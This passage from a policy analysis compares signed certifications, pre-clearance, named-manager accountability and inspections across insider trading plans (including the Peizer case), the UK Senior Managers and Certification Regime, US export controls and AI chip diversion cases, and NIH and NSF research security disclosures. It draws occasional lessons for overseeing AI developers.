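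One result hints that something besides the waiting period mattered. Kim and colleagues looked separately at insiders with no record of selling within 90 days of adopting a plan, whom the new wait should not have affected much. Their plan sales also became less opportunistic, generally by at least as much as those of insiders who had sold sooner. The new statement may have made them more careful, but so might the publicity about abuses of trading plans. This particular comparison also does not use sales outside plans to adjust for the better stock market.

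Honigsberg and Jackson add that trading may also have improved because companies tightened their own rules, including pre-clearance. Law firms urged them to do so in the years around the amendment, and one firm recommended waiting periods before the SEC required them. The improvement was concentrated at companies with weak controls, which had the most to gain from the SEC's rule but also the most room to improve their own rules. If those companies did tighten their rules, pre-clearance explains some of the improvement credited to the amendment.

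A cleaner test might use insiders who are neither directors nor officers, such as some large shareholders. They have to wait only 30 days and don't have to sign the statement. But they know less about the company's daily business, so even that comparison would need care.

### The Peizer case

Terren Peizer, the founder of the healthcare company Ontrak, signed several such statements before the SEC required them. The SEC's *Complaint* (2023) alleged that he had acknowledged Ontrak's insider trading policy in writing. The policy gave the end of an important contract as an example of inside information. By spring 2021, Peizer, then executive chairman, knew that Ontrak's largest customer, the insurer Cigna, was unhappy and might leave.

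One broker offered Peizer a trading plan with a waiting period of at least 14 days. Peizer went to a second broker, which recommended 30 days but did not insist. On May 10 Peizer adopted a plan stating that he was "not aware of any material nonpublic information", and sales began the next day. On August 13, the day an Ontrak salesperson told him that Cigna would probably leave, he made the same statement in a second plan. Ontrak announced Cigna's departure six days later, and its shares fell 44%. The SEC calculated that Peizer had avoided losses of more than $12.7 million.

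Peizer had also obtained permission inside the company. Prosecutors said he got it by falsely certifying to the chief financial officer that he was not acting on inside information (Gerut, 2025, *Former CEO sentenced to prison after first-ever prosecution for stock sales*). Peizer's lawyer denied that he had traded on inside information and thought the approval helped his case, since Peizer had shown his plans to management and the compliance officer. The Justice Department said that the compliance officer had warned Peizer about selling without a waiting period, according to a statement reposted by 100percentbronx (2024).

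In June 2024 a jury convicted Peizer of securities fraud and insider trading, in the first criminal case based only on trading plans. A judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison a year later. President Trump pardoned him in January 2026, and in March the court dismissed the judgment and canceled the forfeiture order, according to his lawyers at King & Spalding (2026). Willkie's *SEC dismisses insider trading case against former healthcare CEO* (2026) reports that the SEC agreed on August 7 to dismiss its civil suit as well. No case against him remains, which probably makes his prosecution less of a deterrent to others who might sign a false certification.

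Dunshee (2026), in *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, thinks a similar case is unlikely now that executives must wait 90 days. The dates mostly support this. Ninety days from May 10 was August 8, so under the present rule Peizer could have started selling about eight trading days before the announcement. At the plan's basic rate of 11,000 shares a day, he would have sold roughly 88,000 shares by then, compared with the 641,357 that the SEC said he sold while holding inside information. Sales under the second plan could not have started until November. The new written statement would have added little, because Peizer had already signed nearly the same words twice.

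### What the approver and the broker add

Unlike a later statement, pre-clearance has a second person check the trade before it happens. That person may know about a merger or an unhappy customer that the employee has never heard of, so the check can catch honest mistakes as well as lies.

Requiring permission works only if the approver uses their own knowledge. If Ontrak's approvers relied on Peizer's word, their approval added little to his signature. An approver who knew about Cigna could have refused, whatever Peizer signed. Refusing the company's founder and chairman is also hard, and an approver's own pay can make it harder. Morse, Wang and Wu (2015) found in *Executive Gatekeepers* that general counsels whose pay depended more on the share price did less to prevent securities fraud.

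More specific wording would help here too. Peizer's lawyer argued that prosecutors had distorted the meaning of "material" information. That argument would have been much harder to make if Peizer had been asked whether any large customer had threatened to leave.

A broker's records show trades by employees who never asked the company for permission. The broker creates these records in the ordinary course of business, and employees can't alter them to match the company's log. A rule requiring approval before an AI model is trained, used internally or released would need a similar record that the people seeking approval could not edit. Outside records also help investigators find cases that nobody reports. The Justice Department brought the Peizer case as part of a program that searches trading data for suspicious trading plans, and the brokers' emails showed that he had asked about waiting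 periods before choosing a firm that didn't require one.

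## The United Kingdom's responsibility and fitness regime for bank staff

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime combines advance permission, yearly certificates and compulsory training in one set of rules for people who work in finance. It is run by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets. After a decade, the government plans to keep the part that names responsible managers and remove the yearly certificates from the law.

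### Why Parliament wanted names

In 2013, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that senior bankers had avoided blame for failures around the 2008 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), critics of the earlier system also complained that regulators had to approve too many people, which distracted them from the few who made the important decisions. The new regime took effect for banks in March 2016. Parliament and the regulators extended it fully to insurers in December 2018 and to most other financial firms a year later.

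### Named managers and reasonable steps

Each of a bank's most senior people, including the chief executive, the head of finance and the chair of the board, has a written statement of responsibilities. Some duties come with the job, such as the head of operations' responsibility for the bank's technology. The bank must assign others, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, to a named senior manager. It then combines these responsibilities in a "management responsibilities map". If nobody on the map is responsible for outsourcing, the regulator can see the gap before a supplier fails. An AI developer's map could name the people responsible for protecting model weights and for testing models before release.

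A regulator must approve senior managers before they start. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146. Applicants withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone. Some of the withdrawals were probably refusals in effect, but outsiders can't tell how many.

Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control the part of the business they are responsible for. If something goes wrong there, the regulator decides whether the manager is at fault by considering what a person in that job could reasonably have done, given the firm's size and complexity, and whether the manager properly arranged and monitored any delegated work. Unlike American prosecutors pursuing a chief executive for certifying false accounts, the regulator doesn't have to prove that the manager knew about the problem, so a manager who avoids asking questions is at greater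 risk than one who asks.

### One employee's year

Some staff below the senior managers, such as traders and financial advisers, do work that could seriously harm the firm or its customers. Their employer must certify that they are fit for their roles before they start and every year afterwards, but regulators don't approve them. According to the law firm BDBF, about 139,000 people held these roles in June 2025.

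When a mortgage adviser joins a new bank, the bank asks the adviser's relevant employers from the previous six years for references that cover past conduct. It then assesses the adviser's honesty, competence and financial soundness, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. It must also train the adviser in the conduct rules, which require staff to act with integrity, to work with due skill, care and diligence, and to be open with regulators. These rules cover nearly everyone at the bank except support staff such as cleaners. They apply whether or not the employee has promised to follow them, whereas Dutch bankers swear an oath.

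In September the bank discovers that the adviser exaggerated a customer's income on a loan application, and it issues a formal written warning. It must report the warning to the regulator, as it would a suspension, dismissal or pay cut for breaking the rules. The certificate comes up for renewal the following March. The FCA recommends building the assessment into ordinary performance reviews and using a panel that includes senior managers for marginal cases. The panel might decide that the adviser has learned from the mistake and renew the certificate.

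If the bank refuses to certify the adviser, the adviser can no longer do that job. The bank must explain in writing what it will do next, and might move the adviser to a role that needs no certificate or dismiss them. The next employer would learn about the refusal from the reference. The PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on their reference. A refusal can therefore do lasting damage to a career, which gives a sympathetic manager a reason to renew a doubtful certificate. The manager also has a financial reason to renew it if the employee is profitable.

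Firms also reported little misconduct. In about four and a half years, they sent the PRA 104 notifications about certified staff and 16 about senior managers, numbers the PRA thought modest. Staff may have behaved well, or firms may have dealt with problems informally to avoid reporting them.

### What firms told the regulator

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA reviewed regulatory data, interviewed practitioners and surveyed its own supervisors. It also sent a voluntary survey to 140 of the firms it regulates, and 120 replied.

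| Reported effect of the regime | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Better behavior across the industry | 94% of senior managers, 96% of the units running the regime |
| Better working practices for themselves and close colleagues | 83% of senior managers |
| Better handovers between senior staff | 94% of firms |
| Certification mostly or always effective in improving conduct | 86% of firms |
| More risk aversion in the industry | Half of firms |

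These answers came from the senior manager in charge of introducing the regime at each firm and from the unit that ran it, so respondents were assessing their own work for their regulator. The PRA acknowledged that this called for caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the survey covered less than a tenth of some 1,500 firms. Sample size matters less than who answered, because 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 if they answer candidly.

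The evaluation also cites a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, which asked ordinary bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because employees had less reason to praise the regime. But the regime began in 2016, so there is no earlier figure, and the survey's coverage widened over the period, which could account for some of the rise.

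Firms also cut pay after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, although the PRA couldn't tell whether the regime had led to more or larger cuts. The evaluation doesn't compare misconduct before and after 2016, which a test of the regime would need to do.

### Investigations and penalties

Regulators have punished very few people under the regime. By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020). The PRA had opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016, but the cases it had brought by then mostly concerned breaches of older rules.

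Figures that the FCA released in November 2024 show that new investigations into senior managers had almost stopped:

| Year | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 |
| 2024 (to November) | 1 | 16 |

The FCA closed 32 investigations over this period, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) counted only two senior-manager cases in which the FCA had taken action. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported 68 investigations since 2017 and two final notices, the formal decisions that end an enforcement case. Activity then picked up somewhat. The FCA opened seven cases against senior managers, three of them chief executives, between November 2024 and July 2025, according to the law firm Ashurst.

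In the best-known case, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. That case had little to do with responsibility maps. A later case centred on the duty to take reasonable steps. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system in 2018, which left many customers unable to use their accounts. The PRA found that he had not done enough to make sure TSB's main supplier was ready to run the system.

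### Whether clear responsibility changes decisions

The regime's defenders can reasonably say that it works more through supervision than through fines. PRA supervisors increasingly ask a bank to name the senior manager who will deal with a particular risk. Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, told bankers in 2018 that supervisors would ask who was "on the hook" for each priority and how success or failure would affect that person's pay. A manager who expects those questions has a reason to look into the problem first, even if a fine is very unlikely. In a 2019 survey by the PRA, about 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

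The improvement in handovers is more convincing than the general praise because it is specific and has an obvious reason. A manager who takes over a department will have to answer for its problems, so they want their predecessor to disclose them, even if nobody is fined.

Critics say the regime mostly produces paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarizes 58 responses to a government consultation. Firms complained of having to update statements of responsibilities for temporary cover and small changes in reporting lines. Companies with many certified staff said they carried out thousands of assessments a year without clear benefit.

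The duty to take reasonable steps can also encourage defensive behavior. Managers who may later have to justify a decision will want extensive records, which may protect them without protecting customers. Some firms told the PRA that risk aversion had increased partly because they didn't know how much documentation it expected. The PRA also heard concerns that firms might try to avoid risk by replacing a senior manager with someone from a similar background.

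The regime was partly meant to make bankers more cautious after the 2008 crisis, so the increase in risk aversion isn't necessarily a failure. The survey doesn't distinguish a banker who turns down a reckless loan from one who asks for extra signatures on a sound one. Only a few firms said that people were passing decisions too far up the hierarchy. There is moderately good evidence that named responsibility changes how managers work, but the evidence for the yearly certificate is little more than firms' opinions of it.

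### Taking the certificate out of the law

Later opinions differ from those, though this may be because different people gave them. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification requirement from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as part of a plan to halve the regime's burden on firms. A large majority of respondents agreed. Several said that the certificate had become a formality and offered little assurance beyond what firms already recorded internally. A small minority said that certification supports accountability below the top level, and some worried that standards would become inconsistent without it, especially at smaller firms.

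Five years earlier, 86% of the firms in the PRA's survey had called certification mostly or always effective. The two groups of respondents were different, but both had reasons to answer as they did. The firms surveyed in 2020 were telling a regulator how well they had carried out its rules. In 2025 the government was offering to remove some of the rules, and most of the organizations that responded were financial firms or their trade associations. Neither exercise tested whether certificates prevent misconduct.

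HM Treasury's response, published in April 2026, confirmed that the government would go ahead. The government will also repeal the statutory duties to train staff in the conduct rules and to report breaches, although regulators can put similar requirements in their own rulebooks. For some senior roles, firms will be able to notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that this could let unsuitable people into these roles.

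Some smaller changes are already in force. Since July 10, 2026, firms no longer have to certify the same person separately for overlapping roles, according to BVRLA's *FCA confirms SM&CR Certification Regime update* (2026). Removing the certificate altogether requires an act of Parliament. The bill that would do this started in the House of Lords in May and was still before the House of Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

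The regulators opened consultations on the replacement rules on October 22. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that firms would still have to check that staff are competent and suitable, but without the formal certificate. For most staff below senior manager, firms would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal. Under that rule, the mortgage adviser's bank would have to report the September warning only if it was final.

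The FCA expects the whole package to save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what the regime costs them. It concedes that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and relies on firms' remaining duties and the accountability of senior managers to limit the risk. The consultation closes on January 22, 2027. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of that year and bring them into force in the second half, if Parliament passes the bill in time. *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, wants the changes sooner.

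## Export control statements by employers and buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. It relies on signed statements from employers and foreign buyers about matters such as what a foreign engineer will learn at work or where a buyer will keep a server. These matters are harder to observe than the employees a British bank certifies, whom it sees every day, and BIS can check only a small fraction of what employers and buyers tell it.

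### When sharing knowledge is an export

When an engineer in California explains a controlled chip design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, this legally counts as exporting the design to India. Such a disclosure is called a "deemed export", and the employer may need a license for it. *Export Controls* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, explains that a conversation or a look at a document can be enough. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or to some protected groups, such as people with asylum.

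Before sharing the technology, the employer has to work out whether it is on the government's control list and whether sending it to the employee's home country would require a license. Some exceptions apply, and the results of fundamental research are generally exempt.

Even a careful employer can misjudge whether its foreign staff need export licenses. Under BIS's reading of the rules, information about using a controlled machine is itself controlled only if it covers all of installing, operating, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing it. This is meant to let foreign researchers operate a machine without learning enough to copy it. In 2008 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, asked the Commerce Department whether its foreign scientists needed licenses. Commerce said that NIH should apply, and NIH submitted 37 applications over the next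 17 months. A Commerce official then told NIH that its research was exempt, although the definition had not changed. An NIH administrator certifying whether licenses were needed could have given opposite answers in 2008 and 2010, following official advice each time.

### The export question on visa petitions

Since February 20, 2011, employers have had to answer an export question on Form I-129 when they seek an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, or one of a few similar visas. According to a fact sheet by BIS and DDTC, the State Department office that controls arms exports, the employer must certify that it has reviewed the export rules and check a box stating either that it needs no license to release technology to the worker, or that it needs one and will withhold the technology until it gets the license. The law firm Masuda Funai notes that the employer signs under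 penalty of perjury.

The person who signs for a large university can't know what happens in every laboratory, so universities use a form of sub-certification. A 2018 questionnaire at UCLA required the signer to acknowledge that individuals, including the lead researcher, could face civil and criminal penalties for a violation. A reviewer then read the answers and recommended which box to check. This arrangement is better than many of the sub-certifications behind company accounts, because someone who knows the rules looks at the facts before the university certifies.

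GAO's figures for the years before the form appeared help explain why officials wanted it. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, the government approved about 1.05 million H-1B visas in technical fields for people from 13 countries that raised security concerns. Deemed export licenses covered only 3,178 people from those countries, or about 0.3% as many. Many of the visa holders needed no license, so the gap does not measure violations. Still, the licenses were oddly distributed across countries. One country accounted for about 818,000 visas and 444 people with licenses, while another accounted for about 149,000 visas and 2,184 people with licenses. Looser export rules for the first country might explain some of the difference.

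Commerce replied that 0.3% was about right, because roughly the same share of ordinary exports needs a license. GAO saw no reason for the two shares to match. It recommended that Commerce examine a sample of visas to find out how many of the employers should have applied for licenses.

Commerce never did the study GAO had recommended. GAO later closed the recommendation as "not implemented", but noted that Commerce had begun to use some immigration data in its enforcement work. Without that study, the share of employers who check the wrong box is unknown. The immigration agency that receives the forms also told GAO in 2010 that it could not track the answers electronically, so an investigator who wanted to compare every chip company's answers with BIS's license records would have had to start from the individual forms.

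Many employers can now truthfully say that they need no license to share advanced AI chip technology with foreign employees in the United States. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it exempted deemed exports from the new license requirements. An American company can therefore show the technology covered by those requirements to a Chinese engineer in its American office without a license. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) reports that officials thought the benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the security risk.

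It is still illegal to send the technology on to China without a license. To prevent that, BIS relies partly on companies' own controls, such as vetting employees and limiting what each can see, but it has no program to assess whether those controls work. The form doesn't show whether they work either, because an employer with excellent controls and one with none would check the same box.

### What a foreign buyer promises

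A foreign buyer of controlled goods typically signs a statement that names the end user, who will ultimately receive the goods, and the end use, or what the goods will be used for. The buyer also promises not to pass the goods on without permission. If the sale needs a license, BIS officers review this information before approving the license. They check that each company may receive the goods and that the stated use fits how the industry generally uses them. The 2024 audit examined 76 of the 17,801 licenses that BIS had approved for China over five years and found that officers had followed the rules every time.

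But these steps mostly test whether a statement is plausible, and a smuggler can give a plausible use for a server as easily as an honest buyer can. Both will sign, because the sale requires it. The likelihood ratio of a buyer's unchecked statement is therefore close to 1. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), a House committee complained in December 2023 that BIS approved most requests to transfer dual-use technology to Chinese companies, even though the companies would probably break their promises not to share it with China's defense sector.

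A buyer's statement is more useful when someone visits the buyer to check it. In what BIS calls an "end-use check", an officer goes to the buyer, looks for the goods and asks how the buyer is using them. The result is rated favorable, unfavorable or unverified. Unverified means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused access or couldn't be found.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year. Only 54 took place before the goods left the United States, compared with about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025. The other 1,786 took place after export, so they could detect a diversion but not prevent it.

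BIS selected 642 shipments for checks in China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, out of 9.35 million exports, or about one in 14,600. This ratio makes the checking look worse than it was, because most exports are harmless and BIS tries to choose risky ones. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that poor follow-up was a more serious problem. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in BIS's records, and no officer had ever made the visit for 23 of those. Managers learned this from the auditors. In another 13 cases the result was unsatisfactory, but staff had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list that triggers extra scrutiny of later sales.

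Better figures on results come from checks aimed at goods that might end up in Russia or Belarus. They appear in a companion report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026):

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
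| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

These percentages can't show how many buyers lie, because BIS did not pick the shipments at random. Staff used different methods to choose them, and some specialists did not know about the official criteria. The favorable ratings are also weaker evidence than they look. The auditors reviewed the files for 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence from the visit. Staff later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not find even the officer's report.

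An unverified result can be strong evidence against a buyer. In one case the company did not respond and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended adding it to a public list of buyers whom BIS could not verify, but nobody nominated it. If a false address has no consequences even after an officer discovers it, a smuggler has little reason to fear signing a false statement.

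The State Department runs a separate program, Blue Lantern, for weapons and other defense goods. Somewhat less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavorable, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That is far above BIS's 6%, but the two programs cover different goods and choose their cases differently, so the gap may have little to do with the buyers.

The shortage of checks is partly due to a lack of money. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS could not afford enough checks abroad, including in countries known for passing American chips on to Russia. GAO reports that BIS's budget roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but that much of the latest increase went to enforcing the Russia controls and to a new office with a different mission.

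### Diverted AI chips

Advanced AI chips are the hardest recent test of buyers' statements because they are very valuable in China and servers are easy to move. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions with 14 defendants. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left. Shipments to those countries didn't need a license at the time, so a false destination was enough to avoid government review. In a Tampa case, prosecutors allege that the buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a real-estate deal.

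By far the largest case involves Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged co-founder Wally Liaw, former Taiwan office head Steven Chang and contractor Willy Sun with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023. The buyers on record were companies in Southeast Asia, but according to the indictment, the servers then went on to China in unmarked boxes.

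In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. According to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer.

The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December. On the eve of the inspection, according to the indictment, Sun and others used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and swap them between machines. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions. A recording captured the work on the stickers. The recording is much better evidence of intent than a purchase form that lists the wrong country, because a defendant could blame the error on a customer.

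Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say Chang is still at large, and they have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

The case shows how a signed statement and an inspection can work together, and how both can fail. Because the buyers had said that specific servers were in a specific place, the conspirators allegedly had to collect thousands of dummy servers and forge serial numbers, which is expensive, involves many people and leaves evidence. But counting machines with the right stickers was not enough, because the people being inspected controlled what the inspectors saw. Switching on a random sample of the servers would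 have exposed the dummies. An auditor of an AI developer would face a similar problem if the developer chose which logs to show.

In October 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China.

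The Commerce Department has responded by relying less on the stated destination. On November 16, 2026, it announced that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a license unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Officials will review many buyers before the chips leave. The exemption still depends on a claim about who the buyer is, though a company's headquarters is easier to verify than its intentions. An obvious way around the rule would be to buy through an American company, as prosecutors say happened in Tampa.

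### Warnings as proof of intent

To convict someone of violating the export laws, prosecutors have to prove that the violation was willful. Officials told GAO this was one reason there were few deemed-export convictions. Commerce thought a signed Form I-129 would rarely be enough to prove willfulness but could support a separate charge of making a false statement.

Training and briefings can supply the missing proof, as the case of J. Reece Roth shows. Roth, a plasma physicist and emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to develop plasma devices for drones. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled data from the project and took project material to China in 2006. The university's export control officer had warned him that the data was controlled. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence.

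In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the appeals court rejected Roth's argument that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data was on the government's list of controlled military items. It was enough that he knew his conduct was unlawful, and the officer's warnings were strong evidence that he did. Without those warnings, it would have been much harder to convict a professor who said he had thought of the work as ordinary university research.

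The warnings did not stop Roth, but we can't tell from one conviction how often warnings work, because people who hear one and cancel the trip never appear in court. The case does show that a warning is more useful as evidence when it is about the person's own project, as the officer's warning to Roth was. A signature at the end of a yearly online course would have proved only that he had once seen the general rules, and a defense lawyer could argue that nobody had told him they covered plasma research.

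This use of warnings also discourages researchers from asking the export office for advice, because one who ignores its advice is in more legal danger than one who never asks. Compulsory briefings partly solve this because they reach everyone. They also give the institution the scapegoating defense that Krawiec described, although it seems fair that prosecutors charged Roth and not the university.

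Form I-129 would probably not have covered Roth's students even if the export question had existed, because the form is for work visas, not ordinary student visas. According to GAO, more than 2 million foreign students and scholars were at American universities in 2019. The safeguard for the students among them is usually the university's own procedures, along with what scientists disclose to their research funders.

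### Whether the statements still deter

These statements make honest companies look up the rules and help prosecutors punish dishonest ones. The best defense of them is that they were never meant to stop determined smugglers.

The first claim is plausible for Form I-129. Officials told GAO that many small and medium-sized companies, especially in biotechnology, had never heard of deemed exports. Commerce had planned to contact about 300 companies and universities in 2007 and 2008, but reached only about 11% of them. The form, by contrast, reaches every employer that files for one of the covered visas, when the employer is about to hire the person concerned. Even if nobody reads the answers, some employers will have discovered that they needed a license, though it is unclear how many. A small company can also check "no license required" because everyone else does.

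The second claim has some support too. BIS's list of convictions for fiscal 2025 includes a man convicted on a single count of filing false export documents in connection with a scheme to smuggle stolen vehicles. Prosecutors did not need a separate smuggling conviction. But he received only six months of home confinement and a $4,000 fine, which would do little to deter anyone moving AI servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

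By BIS's count, civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar 2024 to about $324 million in calendar 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, nevertheless told an audience in 2026 that the financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. The maximum is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000 per violation. Peters was asking Congress for higher penalties, so he had a reason to call the present ones weak. But the $374,000 maximum could really limit penalties for deemed exports, because a conversation between colleagues has no sale price to double.

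Penalties also matter more to some signatories than to others. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, paid $95 million in 2025 over exports to restricted Chinese companies, and Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million in 2026. Companies like these have assets, a reputation and future licenses to lose, while a shell company has none of those and its owners may be abroad. Frontier AI developers resemble Cadence much more than Janford Realtor, so smugglers' readiness to sign false statements is a poor guide to how a developer's executives would behave. The failure to check statements is more relevant, because an AI regulator that never compared them with anything would, like the immigration agency, not know how many were wrong.

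## Research security disclosures and training

Scientists at American universities who apply for federal money must tell the funder who else pays them and where else they work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research outside medicine, use the answers to avoid paying twice for the same project or backing someone who has already promised their time to another employer. Since about 2018 they have also looked for hidden ties to foreign governments, chiefly China's. Much of this research is neither secret nor subject to export controls, and the ties scientists disclose are often lawful.

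### What scientists sign

The current rules go back to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* of January 2021. Lead researchers and other senior staff on a project must disclose every appointment, paid or unpaid, and all other support for their research, including laboratory space and visiting students whose salaries somebody else pays. They must also disclose any participation in a foreign government's talent program, which recruits scientists from abroad. Some of these programs let scientists keep an American job while working for a foreign institution, and some tell members to hide the arrangement from their American employer.

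The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added a requirement that senior researchers certify, when they apply for an award and in every year of it, that they belong to no "malign" talent program (42 U.S.C. § 19232 and the sections after it). It also added a requirement that they certify they completed research security training within the year before applying. NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) and NIH (2026) give most of the dates when the two agencies put these requirements into practice, and a notice by Health Research gives the date of NIH's ban on members of malign programs.

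| Requirement | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| No members of malign programs in senior roles | Awards made after May 20, 2024 | From January 25, 2026 |
| Certification of recent training | From December 2, 2025 | Applications due from May 25, 2026 |

*Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 19237* defines a talent program as malign if it meets two tests. Its sponsor must be linked to a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are named) or appear on a government list. The program must also offer pay, travel, a title or some other benefit in exchange for at least one of nine things, such as recruiting other researchers or keeping the arrangement secret from the funder. Some of the nine are hard for a scientist to judge, such as a contract that the scientist can leave only in "extraordinary circumstances" or any conflict of commitment that breaks the terms of a federal award.

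On Florida State University's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program Certification* (2026), the researcher certifies in one sentence that they are "not a party in a malign foreign talent recruitment program" and acknowledges the criminal and civil laws against false statements. A scientist with a visiting post in Shanghai would have to compare the contract with all nine conditions before signing the certification honestly.

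Membership now disqualifies an applicant, so honest members won't apply, and dishonest ones will sign the same statement as everyone else. Without checks, the signature is not much better evidence than a foreign buyer's promise about where a server will stay. The university's certificate adds little, because the university confirms only that its researchers know the rule and have made their certifications, not that those certifications are true.

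The funders can check these disclosures. The Act lets them demand copies of foreign contracts and suspend an award if a contract interferes with the funded work or duplicates it. Since December 2025, NSF has also required institutions to keep those contracts on file, and it reserves the right to use analytical tools to search proposals for undisclosed ties.

### How often disclosures proved incomplete

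*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIH has received allegations about 721 scientists since 2017 and contacted the employers of 273 of them. By June 2026, it had found at least one serious violation in 236 of those 273 cases (86%), most often an undisclosed grant, and no violation in only 10. The 86% rate doesn't apply to scientists in general, because NIH contacted an employer only after something had raised suspicion. Nobody has checked a random sample of grant holders, so the overall rate of omissions is unknown.

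The table regroups NIH's figures by how each case came to light. Each percentage is a share of the cases in that row.

| How NIH learned of the case | Cases | Serious violation | Scientist resigned or lost job | Scientist removed from grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 135 | 81% | 35% | 62% |
| Self-disclosure | 85 | 88% | 54% | 69% |
| FBI | 53 | 96% | 55% | 68% |

NIH staff found about half the cases themselves by comparing grant documents with published papers. Scientists usually name their employers and funders in their papers, so the papers serve as an outside record, like a broker's statement of an employee's trades.

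Self-disclosure has become much more common. It accounted for 20 of the 158 cases in which NIH contacted an institution in 2018 and 2019, and for 65 of the 115 cases since then. This is the best sign in the figures that conduct changed, though the prosecutions, clearer forms or universities' own reviews could have caused the change. New cases have also declined since 2019, which could mean that scientists are omitting less or that investigators are searching less hard.

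However, scientists in self-disclosed cases resigned or lost their jobs more often than scientists whom NIH staff caught. The self-disclosed cases may have been more serious, and some seem to have come from institutions reporting their own staff, perhaps after deciding to dismiss them. Even so, these numbers are unlikely to reassure a scientist who is considering correcting an old form.

NSF has published much less. Its research security chief said in 2020 that the agency had found 16 to 20 disclosure violations since 2018, all but two of them linked to China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Vast majority of US research institute disclosure violations related to China*.

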